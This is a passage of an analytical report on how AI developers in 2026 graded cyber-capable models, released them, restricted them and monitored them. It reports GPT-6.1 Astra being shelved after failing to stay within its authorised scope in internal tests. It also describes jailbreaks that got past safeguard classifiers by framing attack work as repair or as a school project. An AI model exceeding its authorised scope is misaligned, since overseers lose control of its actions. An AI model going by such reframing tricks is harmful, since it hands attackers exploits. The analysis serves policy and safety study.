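But refusals are only the first layer of defense. OpenAI also runs safeguard classifiers, looks for abuse across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An intruder who needs ten attempts may lose their account after four. A standard for the whole system is more realistic, and would tolerate some jailbreaks if the developer closes the serious ones quickly. A framework could use the severity scales to set that standard, for example by requiring that no known jailbreak above a certain severity is still open on the day of release.

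In early tests of Claude Fable 5, whether the safeguards held depended heavily on the kind of attempt. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tried long, multi-step exploitation work and found that Fable passed every turn to the weaker Opus 4.8. The Amazon researchers got past the safeguards by describing a security review as repair work. The classifiers evidently coped well with requests that looked like attacks but less well with requests that looked like maintenance. Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* quotes Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger, who predicted that a user could get an exploit for a hospital network by calling it a child's science-fair project. That prediction goes far beyond what the Amazon researchers demonstrated.

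Safeguards that were adequate for one model may not be adequate for the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, as thezvi quotes it, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI then adjusted what both new models refuse, but thezvi thinks this solved only part of the problem. A framework therefore has to require that safeguards be tested again for every release, even when the tier stays the same.

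### What developers did in 2026

The fourth premise is about how developers act, so the best evidence is what they did when they considered a model dangerous. The table does not list grades for Anthropic as it does for OpenAI, because Anthropic's framework in January 2026 set a single cyber threshold.

| Model | Grade | What the developer's rules asked for | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
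| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | High, as a precaution | Security controls, and protection against misuse before release | Released it with cyber safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Too powerful for general release | An assessment that safeguards were adequate (January wording) | Gave it only to selected partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | "Cannot rule out" Critical, then Critical | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI had specified them | Paused some work, then released it with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
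| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Critical | As for GPT-6 Astra | Offered it to approved security teams |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | One model with two sets of safeguards | Strong cyber safeguards for general use | Released Fable to everyone and Mythos to approved organisations |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November | Critical | As for GPT-6 Astra | Released both to subscribers and developers, with limits on cyber requests |

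GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Irregular's results suggest this classification was cautious, since the model completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. About a month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By then, the High tier had come to mean a set of protections that OpenAI added to its main products.

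Mythos Preview is the closest example of a model's danger deciding its release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of zero-days, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic offered the model only to the partners in Project Glasswing.

That restriction was temporary and applied to a model without strong safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about two months later, it said its safeguards had become "robust enough for a general release". This is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work, provided Anthropic was right about the safeguards, which the government plainly doubted.

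Astra's tier had clear effects inside OpenAI. From August 7, the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only in training and evaluations. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because they did not yet meet the new security rules.

The more widely reported two-week pause in training is weaker evidence that the tier affected OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI introduced the pause after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. It has cited both that incident and the early Astra results as reasons for slowing down, so it might well have paused without any framework.

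Whether OpenAI did everything its framework required is also debatable. The April 2025 text called for OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified sufficient safeguards, yet some Astra training and evaluations continued in August. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet formally graded the model Critical, or that the work it allowed already met the new controls. A stricter reader could object that OpenAI set the standard, met it and approved the result within 25 days, after the model had already been built.

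### Release, or access to functions?

In every case in the table, the developer released the model to at least some users. The tiers had more influence on which functions each user received than on whether the developer released the model, and they probably delayed some releases by weeks.

The public version of Astra shows this division. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes OpenAI as saying that defenders can use the model for secure code review and patching, but that it refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. The volunteer who maintains the image library can have her code checked and repaired, but she can't get an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. The intruder who submits the same code may also learn where the flaw is, but he has to write the exploit himself or find another tool.

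OpenAI acknowledges that the limits will also block some legitimate work on vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The automatic monitors can interrupt long tasks that have no obvious connection to security.

By November, the highest tier no longer marked an exceptional model. OpenAI had named its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 1. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that vetted organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow within days. Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both Critical, and subscribers got them on the first day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Sol is the cheaper model for everyday work, at $2 per million input tokens.

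PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* objected that OpenAI was now openly selling abilities comparable to those it had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. The article concluded that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders.

Safeguards can stop a public model from doing everything it is capable of. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report on the test, relays OpenAI's reply that the public version has tighter limits and that users need separate vetting for its cyber functions. Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) also describes extra filters on some security requests.

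But PYMNTS is right about the underlying ability, and the reply depends entirely on the safeguards. When OpenAI sells a Critical model to the public, only those safeguards keep ordinary customers from using the restricted functions. A jailbreak that removed them would give any subscriber roughly what the approved teams have. The severity of each jailbreak therefore matters more than it did when developers kept their strongest models private.

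OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra had a different basis. The company shelved the model's planned release in September because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. This was a failure of alignment, which concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The cyber tier can't explain the decision, because OpenAI released both the previous Astra and the next one despite grading them Critical, the highest capability grade.

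### How trusted access works

Under trusted access, a developer checks who an organisation is and what it wants to do before giving it a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. The model still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access if an account looks suspicious.

Project Glasswing was an early form of this. Anthropic ran it with the US government and expanded it in June 2026 from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Daybreak is OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's later Cyber Verification Program. In November, OpenAI began using Daybreak to offer GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope researchers set, according to OpenAI's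 *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

Giving a capability to only a small group may do little for everyone else's security. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". The size of the group matters less if its members make software that everyone uses, because a single patch can protect thousands of hospitals. But limited access still leaves out people like the volunteer with the image library, whose code may be just as widely used and who has no security department to fill in an application.

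Admitting more partners raises the risk that an intruder will gain access through one of their accounts. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting this happen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is then about 39% with 50 partners (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and 87% with 200. The developer can reduce the damage by spotting unusual use quickly, but vetting that only checks applicants' identities will not stop an intruder from using a stolen password.

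None of this is possible with a model that anyone can download, because the developer doesn't control the machines it runs on. Even if no prompt could jailbreak the model, users could undo its refusal training. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same, which is why frameworks require security controls as well as refusals.

For a downloadable model, a tier would have to decide the release, because the developer can't offer patching to the public while restricting exploit-writing to approved teams. It also can't reverse the release if tests later show that the model is more dangerous than expected. One alternative is to train a model that lacks the dangerous skill. The Carnegie Endowment mentions this approach but warns that it has its own difficulties. In cybersecurity, it would probably also remove skills that maintainers need.

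### Will a developer wait?

Whether a tier can decide a release depends partly on what developers have promised. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. The index rests on the judgements of seven outside experts, some of whom called these changes a "moving goalpost".

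Anthropic made its change in February, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse this and that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It also criticises Google DeepMind for leaving unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of its executives.

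The argument for such conditions is serious. If one developer stops and an equally capable rival does not, the rival's model still creates the danger, and the more careful company has less influence over what happens next. In cybersecurity, a pause also keeps a useful tool from defenders, which was Stamos's objection to the Fable 5 shutdown.

This argument supports a narrower exception than the one Anthropic reportedly adopted. A rival that is close behind may still have good safeguards, and then its progress is no reason to release a model without them. A better exception would apply only if the rival was about to make the same dangerous functions available to attackers. OpenAI's 2025 exception for rivals that release models without comparable safeguards was closer to this.

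A condition based on having a lead also stops working when developers are close together, which is when it is most needed, because competition and the temptation to cut short the work on safeguards are then strongest. If three developers are within two months of one another and each has promised to pause only if it is six months ahead, none of them has to pause, even if all three would prefer that everybody did.

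The companies have proposed to solve this by pausing together. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. But each proposal would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms they could verify. No company promised to pause first, and the proposals didn't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

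The index used evidence up to June 3, so it could not take into account August, when OpenAI slowed its own work while competitors carried on. Besides the two-week pause, OpenAI held back its largest planned run until August 28 and reported great cost and delays to its research. These actions and the decision to give up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

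The delays were also fairly short. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first said the model might be Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale about seven weeks after the reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. In both cases OpenAI could expect to have something to sell before long, and it judged for itself when the problem was solved. A much harder test would be a model that its developer could not make safe for a year while a competitor was already selling an equally capable one.
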